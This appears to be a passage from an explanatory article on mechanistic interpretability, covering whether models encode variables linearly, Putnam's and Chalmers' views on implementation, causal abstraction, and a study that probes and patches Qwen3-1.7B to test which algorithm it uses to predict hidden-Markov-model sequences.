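Past findings also give some support to the assumption that models encode variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list many variables that researchers have located with linear maps, and they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model encodes nonlinearly. This evidence is partly circular, since most of the searches could only find linear codes. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a nonlinear code, storing a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. The codes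 for one symbol at several positions then lie on a single line, so no choice of subspace can separate them.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear codes because rotations tracked what the models had learned, but they say they cannot formally justify this preference. They also found that rotations sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, as Wu and colleagues had found in Alpaca. This finding and the inflated effects of learned directions are both reasons not to treat linearity as a guarantee.

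*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. A linear map more flexible than a rotation could make the subject's gender control whether a verb was singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tightens the restriction by requiring linear maps that never lengthen a vector, but notes that the map between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique.

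### Does a rock compute?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, an automaton might alternate between states A and B, while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states as it warms up. If we label the rock's first and third states A and the other two B, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton: A, B, A, B. If implementation requires only this, then the claim that a brain or a computer implements some program is trivial.

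*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that Putnam relabels the states after the fact, and that relabelling does not make a wall respond to different inputs with independent outputs. David Chalmers had given a more detailed answer in 1996. He required the system to make the right transitions from states it could have been in, as well as from those it was actually in. He also replaced the automaton's single state with a list of components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock does not meet these requirements because, had it been in a different state, it would not have made the transitions the automaton requires.

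An interchange intervention tests much the same things, one part and one variable at a time. Putnam's problem arises in interpretability despite these tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is in effect a stronger version of Putnam's argument, since the strange maps pass these tests too.

Their definition makes the choice of maps explicit. A researcher first redescribes the network's variables with an invertible map from some permitted class, then groups the new variables and ignores distinctions that don't matter. The network implements the algorithm, relative to that class, if every permitted intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts. DAS looks for this kind of alignment with rotations as the permitted class. The alignment becomes trivial under the theorem's conditions if all invertible maps are permitted.

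Geiger and colleagues give an example where intuition favors the opposite conclusion. The ordinary algorithm for hierarchical equality tests whether each pair of objects matches, then compares the results. A hypothetical circuit instead tests only the first pair and separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of the circuit represents whether the second pair matches, but this can be recovered because the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two results agree. Under this redescription, the circuit implements the ordinary algorithm.

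The interventions look odd, however. To set "the first pair matches" to false, the experimenter must change that value and also replace the rule that produces the final answer with one that uses only the second pair and outputs "yes" if its objects differ.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit runs the ordinary algorithm in a minimal sense, though many people would deny it, because an experimenter can use the redescription to control the circuit. But they deny that every such description explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the same comparison should work for arrows pointing up and down once the child can recognise them. A description that relies on an elaborate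 map, foreign to how the system works, gives no reason to expect this.

On this view, linear maps are justified only if they help predict behaviour on new inputs, and another class of maps may do better in other systems. By the same standard, an algorithm with a slightly lower IIA can be preferable. If a network answers one equality problem wrongly, an algorithm that includes that error fits perfectly, but the general algorithm is simpler and lets us call the answer a mistake.

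Researchers can test for generalisation to new inputs. The nonlinear maps failed this test, as did DAS on the untrained LLaMA network, while the boundary variables in Alpaca passed. But two different algorithms may both generalise, and then researchers have to compare them directly.

### Rival predictors for hidden Markov models

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for language models that continue random sequences generated by *hidden Markov models* (HMMs). An HMM is always in one of several hidden states. At each step, it produces a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state, then moves to another state or stays in the same one.

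Suppose someone tosses one of two coins behind a screen. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 20%, and the person has a 10% chance of switching coins after every toss. If both coins are equally likely at the start, the best prediction after two heads is a 79% chance of another head. After a tail and then a head, it is 56%. A predictor that uses only the last toss gives 73% in both cases. The two histories therefore distinguish a predictor that keeps track of the hidden coin from one that doesn't.

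A language model has a harder job, since nobody tells it the probabilities. It has to work them out from the sequence in its prompt. Dai and colleagues considered four classes of algorithm that can do this:

| Candidate | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | Adds a separate contribution from each of the last n symbols |
| Nonlinear n-gram | Uses a contribution for each possible combination of the last n symbols |
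| Spectral | Counts symbols, pairs and triples, and uses the counts to update a running state |
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly revises explicit estimates of the HMM's probabilities |

With four symbols and n = 4, the linear version has 16 features and the nonlinear one has 256. The researchers also used an *oracle*, which makes the best possible prediction from the true probabilities, and a *bigram* predictor, which uses only the last symbol.

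Dai and colleagues first compared behaviour by giving sequences from 75 HMMs to 12 pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and measuring how far each model's predicted probabilities were from those of each candidate algorithm. The models generally approached the oracle as the sequences grew longer, but no candidate matched them in every setting. Dai and colleagues ruled out only Baum–Welch, because it did well on short sequences while the language models improved gradually. This is good evidence against the version they tested, which is given the number of hidden states in advance, but weaker evidence against all methods that estimate probabilities explicitly.

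They then proved that a transformer can implement each of the remaining three classes, which leaves all three possible without favouring any. A one-layer transformer trained on a single HMM learned something very close to a linear n-gram predictor, but its task was easier because it could memorise that HMM's probabilities during training.

### Probing and patching the candidates

The researchers examined a pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. At every layer, they reduced the state to its leading principal components and trained a linear probe to predict a quantity that one of the algorithms computes. For the spectral method, this was the running state b, and for the oracle, it was the probability of each hidden state. The linear and nonlinear n-gram classes shared the label "soft n-gram". Their quantity was Wz, where z contains the features of recent symbols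 and W contains the weights learned from the sequence so far.

To test whether the model uses the quantity, they also patched the state at the last symbol, using pairs of sequences. They replaced the whole state, then only the principal components, and finally made the smallest change that would alter the probe's reading:

Δh = U M⁺(r_target − r̂_source).

The columns of U are the principal components, M is the probe's weight matrix, and M⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The vector r_target is the quantity the algorithm computes for the target sequence, and r̂_source is the probe's current output. For IIA, the model's most likely next symbol was compared with the algorithm's prediction for the target.

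The main comparison used eight components and two kinds of HMM, each with four states and four symbols. In one kind, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good predictor needs a long memory. In the other, the state changes quickly but the latest symbol nearly reveals it.

When the latest symbol was informative, patching the bigram, spectral or n-gram quantity had a strong effect. When memory mattered, the bigram quantity was still easy to decode, but patching it had almost no effect. The linear n-gram quantity with n = 4 had a clearly stronger effect than the spectral one. The model's predictions were also closer to those of the linear n-gram, nearly matching them by the 64th symbol, and remained further from those of the other two algorithms even after 4,096 symbols.

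The model's early layers also showed the difference between decoding and use. On the sequences that need memory, probes could decode the oracle's probabilities from the first three layers, but replacing the whole state there did not steer the prediction. Later layers can still use the earlier symbols, which the patch leaves unchanged, to recover the original history. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, probes also succeeded but every patch failed. That model predicts these sequences poorly, and patching the whole state cannot make its predictions better than those it would make on the target sequence.

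Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn an approximation based on a limited window of recent symbols, rather than carrying out optimal, step-by-step inference. Their experiments make a pure bigram predictor very unlikely where memory matters and show that a few directions of the residual stream carry information that drives the prediction, but they provide weaker support for the rest of the conclusion.

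One difficulty is that Wz is already the n-gram algorithm's prediction (a score for each symbol), while the spectral state is an earlier quantity from which the algorithm must still compute a prediction. Patching in a finished prediction may work better even if the model reached its own prediction another way, just as a subspace that holds a verdict can pass tests meant to detect a procedure. The bigram result shows that the patched-in prediction must at least be suitable. The researchers also probed for the weights W, which are closer to the core of the algorithm, but their patches changed Wz.

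Dai and colleagues chose pairs of sequences that differed in an algorithm's quantity, but they did not require the n-gram and spectral algorithms to predict different symbols for the target, so some successes count as evidence for both algorithms. The spectral state may also depend on directions with little variance, which the leading components leave out.

The linear and nonlinear n-gram classes therefore remain possible, while the spectral method and a model that roughly tracks the hidden state are less likely but not excluded. Better-chosen sequences could separate these candidates. For example, two long sequences could end in the same four symbols but differ just before them. A predictor with a window of four would give the same answer for both, apart from small effects of differences in what it had learned, while one that tracks the hidden state would often give different answers. In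 the slow HMMs, the influence of an earlier state falls to 90% of its previous value at each step, so about 66% would remain after four steps if the symbols in between revealed nothing about the state.

An experimenter could distinguish linear from nonlinear n-gram predictors by changing one symbol inside the window and measuring how much the model's scores for the next symbol change. In a linear predictor that produces such scores, the change is the same whatever the neighbouring symbols are, while in a nonlinear one it can depend on them.
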